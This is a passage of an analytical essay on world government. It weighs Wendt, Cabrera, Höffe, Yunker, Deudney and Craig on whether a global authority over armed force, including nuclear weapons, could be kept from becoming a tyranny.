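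In 2003 he relied less on democracy, because he thought that equal recognition, prosperity and efficiency might matter as much to a government's legitimacy, and perhaps more in a world state. A Hegelian world state might therefore give everyone the same legal rights but very little say in who governs. Republican theorists would call this domination if nobody could check the rulers, however equally they treated their subjects.

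Wendt's most persuasive reply is that the present system of sovereign states is itself a despotism "of the worst kind". Every sovereign state claims the right to kill foreigners when it judges that its security requires this. Wendt points out that the invasion of Iraq killed thousands of Iraqis, who had no say in the decision and no redress. If the American army had devastated a neighbourhood in Cleveland to clear out a gang, the people in charge would have faced serious consequences.

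A critic of world government who cares about domination has to take this seriously, because the Iraqis were already at the mercy of a power they could not check. A world state that had to justify its violence to Iraqis as well as Americans could be a great improvement. But about 190 states now have this power, and people threatened by one can sometimes flee to another or get its help. A world state would take away that protection and offer accountability in its place. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how accountable the world state would be. Wendt says that it would surely do better than today's states, but he assumes more of this than he shows.

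### The power to name enemies

Wendt's definition of sovereignty makes the problem worse. In the lecture, Wendt adopts the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever "decides the exception", meaning what to do when the rules give no clear answer. Over force, this is the power to decide who is an enemy, inside or outside the state, and therefore whom the armed forces may kill. Wendt would move this power from today's states to the world as a whole.

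A country can name outsiders as its enemies, but a world state has no outsiders, so every enemy it named would be one of its own subjects.

Limiting a world state to controlling violence protects against despotism less than one might expect, because somebody has to decide what counts as violence. Suppose a government turns away inspectors, a newspaper urges soldiers to disobey, or a province holds a referendum on leaving. Each could be ordinary politics or the start of an armed revolt. If the world state decides which, it sets the limits of its own power in the area where mistakes kill the most people. Wendt could reply that a large assembly or a court might decide, since he does not require a single leader. That would be safer than one person deciding, though an assembly can also declare a minority to be enemies.

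Wendt's own argument for the last stage raises a further difficulty. He says that recognition which nobody can enforce is "not really recognition at all", because it depends on the goodwill of whoever gives it, so he thinks a voluntary alliance is not enough. But if nobody can make a world state respect its subjects' rights, its recognition of them also depends on its goodwill. Wendt says that the members would constrain the world state much as citizens constrain countries today, and he mentions representative democracy and subsidiarity, but he does not explain what would happen if the centre ignored them.

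### What equal recognition would require

Timothy Burns argues in *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015), which began as a reply to Wendt, that guaranteeing equal recognition as a safeguard against despotism would produce despotism. The old empires, he says, left their subjects more or less alone as long as they bowed when the emperor passed. A state meant to guarantee equal recognition could not leave them alone. It would have to punish private discrimination and insults, and then break up the religious and local communities that consider some ways of life better than others. To do this, it would watch people so closely that the KGB and the Gestapo would "look like amateurs".

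Burns cites British and Canadian laws against inciting hatred, and the European Union's regulation of small details of daily life, as early signs. He also thinks Wendt misunderstands Kant. Better technology lets a government reach distant people, but it does not make them into a community that can govern itself, and it may help the government rule without them.

Much of this is exaggerated. Nation states, which Burns is defending, made the British and Canadian laws, so those laws are weak evidence about a world state in particular. Thin recognition, or legal standing, also requires much less of a state than thick recognition, or esteem. A court can uphold a rule that nobody may be enslaved without punishing insults. In the draft Burns quotes, Wendt says that only thin recognition matters to the argument, because no state can create the thick kind.

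The published article gives Burns a better case, because Wendt dropped that restriction. There he says that demands for thick recognition do matter when people want the state to turn them into legal rights. He adds that such demands can take any form and that nobody can predict which will become legal demands. He requires only that people pursue them peacefully and accept the state's authority. Even so, a state that depends on people feeling recognised will often be under pressure to add to its rules.

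Thin recognition alone could lead a world state to regulate far more than violence. Suppose a country denies women legal personhood but never threatens its neighbours. If the world state leaves that country alone, the women there are not equal members, and by Wendt's own test the world state is not fully Hegelian and could be despotic. If it intervenes, it must make rules about marriage, property and schooling, which Wendt wanted to leave to countries. Eisenhower faced much the same choice at Little Rock. Wendt sets aside struggles within countries to simplify his argument, so he does not say which option he would choose.

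The lecture also widens the scope to immigration. Wendt argues that immigration controls are illiberal because they make people's chances in life depend on where they were born, and he uses this as part of the case for a world state. But a body that controlled only violence would leave those controls in place.

A world state could try to stay between the two extremes by enforcing a short list of basic rights, such as protection from murder, slavery and religious persecution. Its scope would be wider than violence between countries but much narrower than any national government's. This is probably the most defensible version of Wendt's proposal. But most violations of these rights happen inside countries, often out of sight, so the world state would need a wider scope and a longer reach than Wendt's phrase "a quite minimalist entity" suggests.

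In *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*, W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz (2018) doubts that a world state would bring peace. He argues that if struggles for recognition continue inside it, as Wendt admits they will, it cannot solve the problem of human violence, and that coercion did not save earlier empires such as the Soviet Union. He also draws on Hans Morgenthau, who cited research that counted 278 wars between 1480 and 1941 and classed 28 percent of them as civil wars.

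Wendt replies in effect that struggles would go on as they do within countries now, but that enforceable law would keep them from becoming wars. The figures are some reason for hope, since 72 percent of the wars were not civil wars, and a world state is supposed to prevent wars of that kind. But part of the improvement would only be a change of name, because a war between India and Pakistan under a world state would count as a civil war.

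Korab-Karpowicz would rather strengthen the United Nations, with states keeping their sovereignty and the Security Council organising their common defence. Nobody would then have the power to name enemies for the whole world. But he also describes how the United States invaded Iraq and Russia annexed Crimea without the Council's authorisation, and Wendt thinks only a world state can control such violence by great powers. Korab-Karpowicz puts his hope in prudent diplomacy, but both governments were free to ignore it.

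## Can federal and democratic institutions keep a world government from tyranny?

Luis Cabrera, a political scientist at Griffith University, says more than Wendt about how to restrain a world government. He would divide its power among several levels, make it face elections, and let anyone it wrongs take it to court. These measures meet some of the classical objections quite well, but they do not minimise the government's power. Cabrera wants it to secure a long list of rights for everybody, which would give it a say in most of what national governments now do.

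### What Cabrera wants a world government for

In *Global Government Revisited*, Cabrera (2017) argues more from global justice than from peace. He thinks that if all people are morally equal, the country where someone is born should not decide so much about their life. He cites figures from the 2010s showing that more than 70 percent of people lived on $10 a day or less, and about 1.5 billion lacked food, shelter, schooling, health care or some other necessity. Yet each state is responsible for its own population, however little it can afford. Cabrera calls this system "separate but equal", the phrase American courts once used to justify racial segregation.

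He doubts that more decent states would be enough, because the system has three biases that good intentions will not remove. Leaders favour the voters and elites at home on whom they depend. People also regard a government as a trustee for its own population, so one that spent heavily on foreigners could seem to be failing in its duty. Finally, people judge their own country's conduct leniently even when they try to be fair. John Locke and James Madison thought this leniency was a strong reason to have a common government, since a dispute needs a judge who is not a party to it.

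A court with binding judgments might correct the third bias. The other two affect who gets money and who may enter a country, so correcting them requires a body that can move resources or people across borders.

Charities and networks of cities already do some of this work. In the *Author's Response to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, Cabrera (2017) argues that they cannot replace a government because a charity may choose whom to help, while a government is responsible for everyone in its territory. Cabrera adds that only a government has the job of making everyone do their share.

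The rights come mainly from the United Nations covenants and include food, health care, housing and education, as well as fair trials, free speech, freedom of religion, and protection from torture and slavery. Cabrera would add a right against discrimination based on birthplace, which he says would entail much freer migration. The global institutions would also help decide how to distribute resources and opportunities, and would bind countries on climate change.

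Cabrera describes his design as "powers-limited", and subsidiarity would leave many decisions with countries and towns. A national ministry would presumably still run the schools, but if it ran them so badly that children were denied an education, a higher level could overrule it. The system's scope is therefore very wide, even if the centre does little of the work.

### How he would restrain it

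Cabrera proposes elected assemblies for countries, regions and the whole world, with a global executive, a cabinet and a professional civil service. A constitution would set out the powers of each level and the rights of individuals. Regional and global courts would hear complaints, and so would ombudsmen, who investigate the government on behalf of citizens.

The right to complain matters as much to Cabrera as the right to vote. He gives the example of Dalit activists in India, members of the castes once called untouchable, who have asked United Nations bodies, the European Parliament and the US Congress to press the Indian government over caste oppression. Hindu nationalist politicians have called them disloyal for it. None of these bodies can order India to do anything, whereas the decisions of Cabrera's institutions would be binding.

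Allowing individuals to sue is a good answer to the worry that the public would pay a world government too little attention. Voters can punish an abuse only if many of them notice it, but a lawsuit needs only one wronged person and a lawyer. However, courts have no soldiers to enforce their judgments. The global executive could enforce a judgment that India ignored, but if the executive itself ignored one, somebody else would have to be strong enough to make it obey.

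Cabrera therefore proposes dispersing armed force. In his 2004 book *Political Theory of Global Justice*, quoted in Yunker's *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (2015), he says that the highest level of government need not have a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Each region would keep forces for its own emergencies. The centre might also have some, to reinforce the regions in a crisis or to help stop a region that became aggressive. In the 2017 essay, he hopes that such a mixture could balance "capacity to protect rights and capacity to threaten them".

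Suppose, for illustration, that the centre had 25 percent of the world's forces and each of five regions had 15 percent. The centre could defeat one region, as it might have to if a regional army took part in a massacre. Any two regions together could defeat the centre. But if a tyrant at the centre won over two regions, together they would have 55 percent and could dominate the rest. Dispersing forces makes tyranny harder, because the tyrant needs allies, but not impossible.

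The arithmetic also assumes that nobody has nuclear weapons, since a region with a few hundred warheads could defy everyone else. Cabrera makes the same assumption, but he doubts that governments will give up their warheads until deep integration has made each of them feel safe without them. The balance would therefore have to work among nuclear powers for most of the transition to a world government.

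As a last safeguard, Cabrera holds his whole proposal provisionally. He values institutions only as means of protecting rights. If regional unions turn out to weaken rights, he would not support further integration, and if a world government threatened to do much more harm than good, he would reject it. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to integrate further. It helps less once a world government exists, because people who conclude that it was a mistake may no longer be able to undo it.

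He is similarly modest about the rights themselves. In the reply, he previews his 2020 book, *The Humble Cosmopolitan*, which draws on B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who was the chief architect of India's constitution. Humility here means accepting other people as equals, listening to them, and not treating any list of rights as final. This helps answer the charge that a world government would impose Western values on everyone. It also leaves the government's scope open, because revisions can add rights to the list.

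### Would a democratic world government behave well?

The Great Transition Initiative (GTI), an online forum, published Cabrera's essay and invited responses. In *Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, Cocks (2017) agrees with most of Cabrera's criticism of sovereign states but thinks Cabrera assumes too easily that global institutions would be ethical. Cocks argues that the people who now profit from oil, or kill their neighbours over religion, would still be there after the reform. He adds that officials who barely understand local conditions in one country would understand even less about the whole world, and that a person's voice, already weak among 323 million Americans, would be "positively swamped" among 7.5 billion people.

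Cabrera replies that he never expected good behaviour to be automatic. Politics would still be a struggle, but people whom governments now ignore would have more ways to press their claims. He points out that India's roughly 815 million eligible voters do not expect to influence large policies as individuals, but they can organise.

Cabrera has the stronger argument about the weight of a vote. A vote among 7.5 billion people counts for about a twenty-third as much as one among 323 million, but even the larger share is close to nothing, and people now have no vote in what foreign governments do to them. Cabrera relies on subsidiarity to answer the objection about remoteness. Cocks anticipates this answer and expects a political fight over which level should decide what. Ethics alone will not settle that fight, and whoever wins it will control the government's limits.

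Cocks also repeats Somin's objection that the victims of a world state would have nowhere to flee. Cabrera's reply does not address this. His proposals would make it much easier to escape a bad national government, since countries would have to admit more migrants, and many refugees today cannot get in anywhere. But the same proposals would leave no refuge from the world government itself, so the exchange is worthwhile only if national governments remain more dangerous than the world government.

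Falk, the international lawyer whose list of minimum features appeared earlier, mostly asks instead whether a world government could ever come about while capitalism rewards profit and governing elites believe in power politics (*Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, 2017). But one case he raises, the 2011 intervention in Libya, does bear on tyranny. Several governments justified intervening by invoking the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine under which outsiders may act when a state fails to protect its own people. Falk thinks they manipulated the doctrine for geopolitical ends, and that this partly explains why Russia and China later refused to let anyone apply it in Syria.

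A world government with a duty to protect everyone's rights would always have a reason to intervene everywhere. Elections and courts might expose a false pretext sooner than the Security Council does, but the longer the list of rights, the easier it is for the government to find a violation in a country it wants to attack.

### Does global justice require a coercive world state?

Many philosophers share Cabrera's aims but reject his conclusion. Charles Beitz, Brian Barry and Simon Caney all hold that everyone's interests count equally, and deny that this commits them to a world state. They hope that national governments, regional bodies and stronger international organisations could achieve these aims together. Dufek (2013) argues in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state* that this is impossible if the moral demands are strong ones, such as equal opportunity for everyone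 on Earth or the full United Nations list of rights.

Barry's proposal illustrates the difficulty. He wanted to tax rich people everywhere for the benefit of poor people everywhere. National governments would collect the money, but outsiders would closely supervise how each country spent it. If a ruling elite stole the money, the outsiders could remove the government and place the country under trusteeship. Barry thought the scheme would need no global corps of tax collectors, because countries would comply partly from moral motives and partly to keep the benefits of membership. Dufek replies that such a scheme needs a large bureaucracy and a political authority to control it. Removing governments presumably requires an army as well.

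Dufek borrows a second example from the philosopher Avery Kolers, in which two neighbouring communities govern themselves. One is libertarian and makes private property inviolable, while the other is communist and abolishes it. Inequality between them will probably grow. Someone who believes in both global equality and dispersed sovereignty must then either let the communities keep their laws and accept the inequality, or give some higher level final authority and the means to enforce its decisions.

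International organisations also tend to gain power of their own. Dufek cites Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's study of the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations refugee agency and the UN Secretariat, which found that each had become partly independent of the governments that created it. Organisations with much larger tasks would need much more power, whether or not anyone called them governments.

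Dufek is convincing about final authority but less so about force. European Union law takes precedence over national law, yet the Union has no army and relies on national courts and officials to apply its rules. But its members are democracies that chose to join. Dufek adds that even they took a long time to build a robust system for protecting human rights, and that in 2013 they had no shared tax system. Countries might accept binding trade rulings without being forced, but still refuse to give up a tenth of their income. If a nuclear power refused, only a very strong world state could make it pay.

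Thomas Pogge argues that even the modest duty not to harm others requires large global reforms, because rich countries uphold an economic order that keeps other people poor. If he is right, a world authority that enforced only this duty would still have a wide scope. Dufek answers that much poverty has domestic causes, and that stopping the harm may require only that governments give up protectionism and keep to rules they have already accepted.

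Dufek shares Kant's fear of despotism and does not want a world state. He recommends weaker demands, limited to a core of human rights, with states still the main actors. He quotes Michael Walzer, who asks whether "a foreign legion of Teachers with Swords" should force open the classrooms of a country that bars girls from school. Cabrera, who is willing to have a world government with some coercive power, could accept Dufek's argument and draw the opposite conclusion.

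On this argument, the reasons for wanting a world authority seem largely to determine its scope. Someone who wants only to prevent nuclear war can be satisfied once the weapons are gone, but someone who wants every human right fulfilled will have a reason to extend the authority's powers as long as any right goes unfulfilled, possibly forever.

### Two federal designs that claim less

The German philosopher Otfried Höffe and the American economist James Yunker both propose federal world governments that would leave much more to countries. Höffe titled a 1993 essay, written in German, "A World Republic as Minimal State." Cubo (2017), in *El proyecto de una república mundial subsidiaria y federal en Otfried Höffe*, explains that the republic's main purpose is to replace force with law between states. Höffe does not think making every country a democracy would be enough, because democracies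 also have conflicting interests, and without a compulsory court each would still judge its own case.

Yunker starts from the fear of tyranny. He thinks the plans for world government drawn up after the Second World War failed partly because rich countries had reason to fear them. Poor countries would have had most of the votes and could have imposed heavy taxes to fund a global welfare state, and rich countries would have had no army and no right to leave. He calls his alternative the Federal Union of Democratic Nations.

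| | Höffe's world republic | Yunker's Federal Union |
|---|---|---|
| Powers assigned | Settling disputes between states; protecting human rights, as a last resort by military intervention after a court ruling; world citizenship alongside national citizenship | Taxes; binding laws; a security force; space exploration; a large investment programme for poor countries |
| Powers reserved to members | Their own laws, courts and politics, within the limits of the world constitution | Everything that does not heavily affect other members |
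| Armed forces | An army and police of its own; members gradually disarm but keep their police | A nuclear-armed force perhaps the size of France's or Britain's; members keep any forces they want, including nuclear ones |
| Voting | Two chambers, one for states and one for citizens | One chamber of about 200, with two separate counts of every vote |
| Right to withdraw | None in Cubo's account | Permanent, at the member's sole discretion |

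Höffe's republic is less minimal than the title of his essay suggests. It would act only where a country's conduct conflicted with the world constitution, but that constitution would include human rights, so almost any national law could come before the world court. His *Democracy in an Age of Globalisation* also has a chapter on "a global social and ecological market", which points to a role for the republic in the economy.

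A more serious problem is that Höffe's world republic would have the only real army once its members had disarmed. He wants disarmament to come before security because he thinks deterrence produces arms races and never a secure peace. The constitution would give countries a right to continue to exist and govern themselves, and a chamber in which to defend that right. These protections would restrain a government that obeyed the constitution, but the members could do little if it stopped obeying.

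Höffe answers Kant by pointing to the European Union, which has extended its law over many countries without becoming despotic. The example supports him on the size of the territory, but it offers little evidence about armed force, because the Union's members have kept their armies and may leave. Höffe's republic would have some control even over countries that stayed out, because its court could judge human rights violations there before every state had joined.

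Yunker's Union has a wide scope but much less capacity. His investment programme alone would be far bigger than any past development aid. He estimates that it could close the gap between rich and poor countries in about 50 years, though his simulations show it failing under less favourable assumptions. The Union would end the programme if it had not clearly worked after 10 or 15 years.

Every law would have to pass two counts. Representatives' votes would be weighted by the population of their districts in one count and by the revenue their districts provide in the other. Each count would require a majority, possibly of 60 percent. Suppose poor countries had 80 percent of the people and provided 30 percent of the revenue. They could win the first count on their own but would need support from rich countries to win the second, and rich countries could pass nothing without support from poor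 ones.

This would probably prevent either group from exploiting the other by law, but it is far from one person, one vote. Voluntary contributions count as revenue, so a rich country could buy more votes by giving more. With a 60 percent threshold, any group that provided over 40 percent of the revenue could block any measure. Cabrera prefers something close to equal votes in the long run, but says that a weighted system might be justified at first if it led to more accountability. Yunker admits that the Union might be unable to agree on much, but replies that the present system is no better protected against deadlock.

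The main protection in his design is the right to leave, which he thinks means little unless a country has an army to back it up. All forces would wear the same uniform and formally belong to the Union, but each member would control its own. A tyrant who took over the Union would face several nuclear powers that were free to leave. The design therefore answers most of the objections about capacity, including Waltz's, because control of the centre would not be worth fighting a world war over.

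These protections cover governments but not the people they rule. Yunker would admit undemocratic countries such as China if they promised to become democratic, with no deadline. A dictator could join, keep a nuclear arsenal and leave if the Union objected to how he treated his people. The Union could not give those people the protection that Cabrera and Höffe want a world government to provide.

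Yunker's Union also could not reliably keep the peace. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drafted the best known of the post-war plans, argued that a world police force could not cope if countries kept even a tenth of the weapons they had in 1960, and Yunker's Union would let its members keep all of their weapons. Some countries might never join, so for a long time, perhaps forever, the Union's decisions would not bind everyone.

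Yunker answers that "limited effectiveness does not mean no effectiveness". He expects the Union to build trust over decades until general disarmament becomes possible. But if the members disarmed, they would lose the means of leaving that he considers essential, and the Union's own nuclear force might be the last one left.

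## Can the world be made secure without giving anyone a monopoly of force?

Höffe's republic would end up with the only army in the world, while Yunker's Union would leave its members able to fight a nuclear war. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, would take ready nuclear weapons away from both the members and the centre. The common institutions he proposes would deal only with the most destructive weapons, so their scope would be even narrower than the scope of Wendt's world state. He would also limit their capacity, so that they would be too weak to rule anyone.

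Deudney's main book, *Bounding Power* (2007), revives an old republican idea that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, where nothing stops armed groups from attacking one another, and hierarchy, where nothing stops the ruler from attacking the subjects. In an earlier article, *The Philadelphian System* (1995), Deudney quotes John Locke, who thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man commanding 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men. A world state that ended war by putting everyone under one armed ruler might therefore leave people less safe than before.

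### Why the early plans for a nuclear monopoly got stuck

Deudney thinks weapons determine how large an area needs this double protection. Industrial warfare overwhelmed countries the size of France and left only continental powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union able to defend themselves. Nuclear missiles then made even them defenceless, so the area that needs protection is now the whole Earth. He compares older states to billiard balls, which survive a collision, and states in the nuclear age to eggs, which break.

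Between 1945 and about 1960, almost everyone who reasoned this way wanted a world state. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024) describes several versions. James Burnham wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, and then to form a world government. Some federalists wanted a full democratic world state, and others wanted a state whose only power was a monopoly of nuclear weapons. The realist Hans Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but could not exist until people felt they belonged to the world as they do to nations. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that even Reinhold Niebuhr, who had argued against world government, decided around 1960 that nuclear weapons made one logically necessary.

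All these writers knew that a world state could become a despotism and proposed many checks and balances. Deudney, who also wrote about the problem in *Going Critical* (2019), concludes that none of the checks seemed strong enough to rely on. This was a problem even for the smallest proposal. A parliament could cut the authority's budget and a court could rule against it, but both would depend on the world's only nuclear power choosing to obey.

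There was also no good way to put the plans into effect. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, a 2016 interview with Luis Cabrera, Deudney says that states have usually formed when one group conquered the others or when several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy because they make countries easier to destroy, but they also make countries harder to conquer. Humankind as a whole has no outside enemy to unite against.

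Deudney argues that a world government does not have to be a world state. National governments need armies, secrecy and a leader who can act fast largely because other countries might attack them. A world government would have no foreign policy, so it could do without these things. He opposes colonising space for the same reason. If Mars had its own armed population, Earth would need a united defence against it, and probably a powerful ruler.

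The argument is good as far as foreign enemies go. But a member that secretly built nuclear weapons would threaten the other members as much as any foreign enemy could, so Deudney has to show that they could deal with it without a ruler.

### Negarchy and the American union

Deudney calls an order that is neither anarchy nor hierarchy a *negarchy*. Takashi Inoguchi, a Japanese political scientist who reviewed *Bounding Power* in 2008, describes negarchy as an order that arises mainly from mutual restraints. Its members have considerable power to stop one another but little power to command. Deudney quotes the American politician John C. Calhoun, who distinguished the positive power of acting from the negative power of "preventing or arresting action". If two people must both turn a key to open a safe, each has negative power over the other, because either can keep the safe shut by refusing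 to turn their key.

His main example is the American union from 1787 to 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system after the city where delegates wrote the Constitution. He argues that the union was not a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but was not a system of independent states either, because its members had given up too much autonomy.

Most of the soldiers available to the early United States government belonged to the states. In 1794 President Washington put down a tax revolt in western Pennsylvania with about 13,000 militiamen from four states. During the War of 1812, which much of New England opposed, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias. Even in 1860, the regular army had only about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million people. By 1957, the governor of Arkansas could no longer withhold his state's troops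 from the federal government.

Other restraints were legal. Only Congress could declare war. Each state had two senators, regardless of population, and its legislature chose them. The framers considered having two executives, like the consuls of ancient Rome, but decided that an army in the field needs a single commander.

The states also kept a balance of power among themselves. Slave states and free states often joined the union in pairs, as Maine and Missouri did in 1820 and 1821, so that neither side would outnumber the other in the Senate. This balance broke down in the 1850s. Deudney notes that after Minnesota and Oregon joined one after the other as free states, the South's position seemed beyond recovery unless the union expanded into the Caribbean.

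Americans also disagreed about who had the final say. Calhoun held that the people of each state had kept their sovereignty, while Daniel Webster and other nationalists said it belonged to a majority of the whole nation. After Abraham Lincoln's election, eleven states tried to leave, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the Civil War that followed. The North's victory turned the union into a nation with a much stronger central government. The historian James McPherson, whom Deudney quotes, observes that people began to say "the United States is" instead of "the United States are".

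This is a mixed precedent for the world. For more than seventy years the members mostly kept the peace with one another, and no president became a dictator. But an ocean separated the members from the European powers, and they had a largely English political culture and plenty of land to expand into. Deudney admits that the system owed something to its time and place.

The restraints also protected only some of the people who lived under them. By 1860 nearly four million Americans were slaves, and the autonomy of the southern states protected their owners. The slaves gained nothing from the restraints their masters' governments placed on one another, and a stronger central government freed them. Deudney himself mentions the union's many attacks on Native American peoples. This is a serious problem for anyone who values negarchy as a protection against domination.

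The system's end is also a warning. When the balance failed, the members fought, and the winner built the kind of central state that the system had avoided. Members of a nuclear union would have less to fight about, because the union would have no say over anything like slavery. But it would still depend on a balance among its largest members, whose relative strength can change, as China's rise has shown.

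### How the nuclear union would work

Deudney would build his union gradually. Governments would keep making arms control agreements, each deeper than the last, until the agreements amounted to a constitution for nuclear weapons.

The central rule would be that nobody, including any international body, may possess deployed nuclear weapons. Governments would list all their plutonium and highly enriched uranium, stop making more plutonium, and reduce enrichment. They would then dismantle every deployed weapon. Deudney discusses three options for the remaining nuclear capability. Governments could give it to a global military guardian, which would be a minimal monopolist. They could burn the material in reactors or bury it. Or they could keep the means of rebuilding weapons. He finds the last option more appealing because the nuclear powers would probably resist the other two.

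He calls this arrangement a *recessed deterrent*. Members would keep what they needed to rebuild weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites with defences against aircraft and missiles. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would closely monitor each other's sites. If Russia began to rebuild, American and Chinese monitors would notice, and their governments could start rebuilding too. Russia would gain little by starting first if its first few bombs could not destroy the other sites. The aim is to "lengthen the fuse", so that a government that decided to use nuclear weapons would have to wait, perhaps for months, before it had any.

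The common institutions would have almost no means of violence. They would be much closer to the inspectorate described earlier than to the armed authority, though they would include courts as well as inspectors. Leaders would lose part of their legal immunity, so a court could try a president who had secretly built a bomb. But the court would probably have to rely on national police to make the arrest, and a president still in office might control them.

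Several authorities would have to agree before anyone used a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and Deudney calls such arrangements despotic. He thinks nuclear weapons have already made the governments that own them more secretive and less accountable, so keeping national arsenals does not protect liberty. In the 2016 interview, Cabrera mentions a related idea from *Bounding Power*, that a global agency could hold part of the launch codes and release it only if certain conditions were met. The agency could prevent a launch but not order one.

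*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* casts doubt on this part of the plan. It argues that nuclear wars are too fast and too destructive for anyone to control adequately, and that the people deciding could never include enough of those affected. Deudney answers the objection about speed reasonably. He would introduce shared decisions only after governments had dismantled the weapons and separated them from rapid delivery systems, so that several people would have time to deliberate. He also thinks that a ban on ballistic missiles, which can reach any country within an hour, deserves more attention. But slowing the weapons down would not make them less destructive. Even if the American president, Congress and courts all agreed to bomb a city in Asia, the people who lived there would have had no vote.

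Members would write these restraints into their own constitutions in parallel, so they would need no common enforcer. They would also teach schoolchildren about nuclear war, and their leaders would take oaths to the union. Deudney suggests that members might occasionally explode a nuclear weapon in some remote place, with the people responsible for such weapons sitting as close as was minimally safe.

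Parallel constitutions would work best where courts and legislatures can block the government. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit on presidential terms. A clause against rebuilding nuclear weapons might be repealed just as easily, although other countries would at least be warned by the vote.

Finally, members could withdraw. This would protect them if the union began to abuse its powers, but it would also let a government leave to rearm, which is why Wendt thinks an alliance is not enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Deudney's union partly remedies this, because a country that left would need time to build weapons, and the other members could rebuild theirs in the meantime. But the result would be an arms race, and members unable to rebuild their weapons would have to depend on those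 that could.

The union would be minimal in three of the four senses. It would have a very narrow scope and little capacity, and it could not extend its own powers if every change required amendments in the member countries. But its reach could be long. Deudney wants governments to publish weapons test results or conduct the tests jointly, and would extend this openness to weapons design laboratories. Nuclear material is easier to monitor than most things because it gives off detectable radiation, but a secret design is harder to detect because it is only information.

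### Craig's case for a world state

The historian Campbell Craig agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons and a world of independent states cannot safely coexist for ever. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), he argues that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons can solve the problem. He thinks a weaker body could not compel a nuclear power to obey, and that sooner or later the two would fight or the body would collapse.

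Craig's main evidence is the 1946 attempt to control atomic weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, commissioned by the US State Department, proposed that the United States gradually hand over its atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, mostly from the West, while the Americans still had their bombs. President Truman and his advisers, who had just learned of Soviet atomic spying, thought even this too risky.

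Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, then presented a harsher version. The United States would hand over nothing until inspection was complete, and the Security Council could punish violators without any country being able to veto it. The Soviet Union already had an atomic project, so accepting the plan would have exposed it to punishment. It abstained when the Council voted.

Craig draws two lessons from this. The first is that neither side would disarm without near certainty that the other had done the same. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a "99% guarantee" was not enough, because a few hidden bombs could decide a war. The second is that Stalin cared less about the plan's terms than about who would run it. Only the United States could then have supplied the inspectors and troops, so the Soviets saw international control as control by the United States.

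Craig thinks Russia and China would see Deudney's union the same way. In a 2012 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Deudney and John Ikenberry called for American power to support the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". If the union must be liberal, Craig argues, only the United States could lead it, and illiberal powers would refuse to join. The liberal members would then have to stay heavily armed against the outsiders, and the world would be much as it is now. The United States could try to gain enough nuclear superiority to force the others to give in, but this would risk a war, and success would produce the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

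Hierarchy might return even if everyone joined the union. Bombs are small and easy to hide, and a single cheat could threaten all the other members. Craig asks how the union could find and disarm every cheat without acquiring the powers of a state.

### How far Deudney can answer

Deudney's best reply to the charge of American rule is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a one-party state with the world's largest nuclear arsenal, called for abolishing nuclear weapons and making the United Nations much stronger. In 1987 he and Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors from each side on the other's territory. They did this without a world state, and neither side was in charge. This makes Craig's claim that institutions constrain nuclear powers no more than they did sixty years ago seem too strong.

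The example has limits. Both countries kept thousands of warheads, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. Gorbachev was also trying to liberalise the Soviet Union, which fits Craig's view that illiberal governments are the obstacle. And the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. Deudney says that arms control did not fail and that governments stopped maintaining it. This is not very reassuring, because a system of mutual restraint has to survive governments that lose interest in it.

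The 2024 design does not require an American leader. The sites would be alike in every country, all members would inspect one another, and countries without nuclear weapons could begin parts of the scheme by themselves. It is less clear whether the members would have to be liberal. In the interview *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney defines republics as associations based on popular sovereignty and mutual limits on power. China could accept limits on its weapons without becoming a republic in this sense, but Deudney also relies on constitutions and courts, which restrain the Chinese government much less than the American one.

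The recessed deterrent partly solves the problem of cheating. The Joint Chiefs were thinking of a disarmed America that could not retaliate against a Soviet bomb. If the United States could rebuild its arsenal, it could tolerate a somewhat greater risk of cheating, because the cheat would eventually face retaliation. Deudney therefore thinks deterrence would continue in a world without actual weapons.

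Deudney's design deals fairly well with a country that starts to build weapons, but much less well with one that never gave them all up, because the others would need time to rebuild theirs. Suppose a government had hidden fifty finished warheads and the others needed six months to rebuild. It could not destroy their fortified sites, but it could threaten their cities throughout those six months and demand that they stop rebuilding. Without ballistic missiles it would have more trouble delivering the warheads, and the other members' conventional armies might defeat it. Even so, a government that feared such a threat would probably hide a few warheads of its own.

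Craig's alternative, a world state, has much the same difficulty. It too would have to find the fifty warheads, and if it failed, it might face a nuclear-armed rebel. Unlike the union, it would have weapons to retaliate with. But because it would have every legal nuclear weapon, Stalin's question about who would be in charge matters even more. Craig says the great powers must compromise and create a state that none of them dominates. If Russia and China would not trust American inspectors, it is hard to see why they would trust a world army.

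Neither plan is close to happening. Inoguchi complained that *Bounding Power* does not explain how to persuade nuclear powers to disarm without much violence or a new hierarchy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the expansion of nuclear arsenals is accelerating, and in the 2024 chapter Deudney calls the prospects for significant arms control dim. He once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he thought it might instead set off a long period of arms racing and further nuclear attacks.

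### What this means for a minimal monopolist

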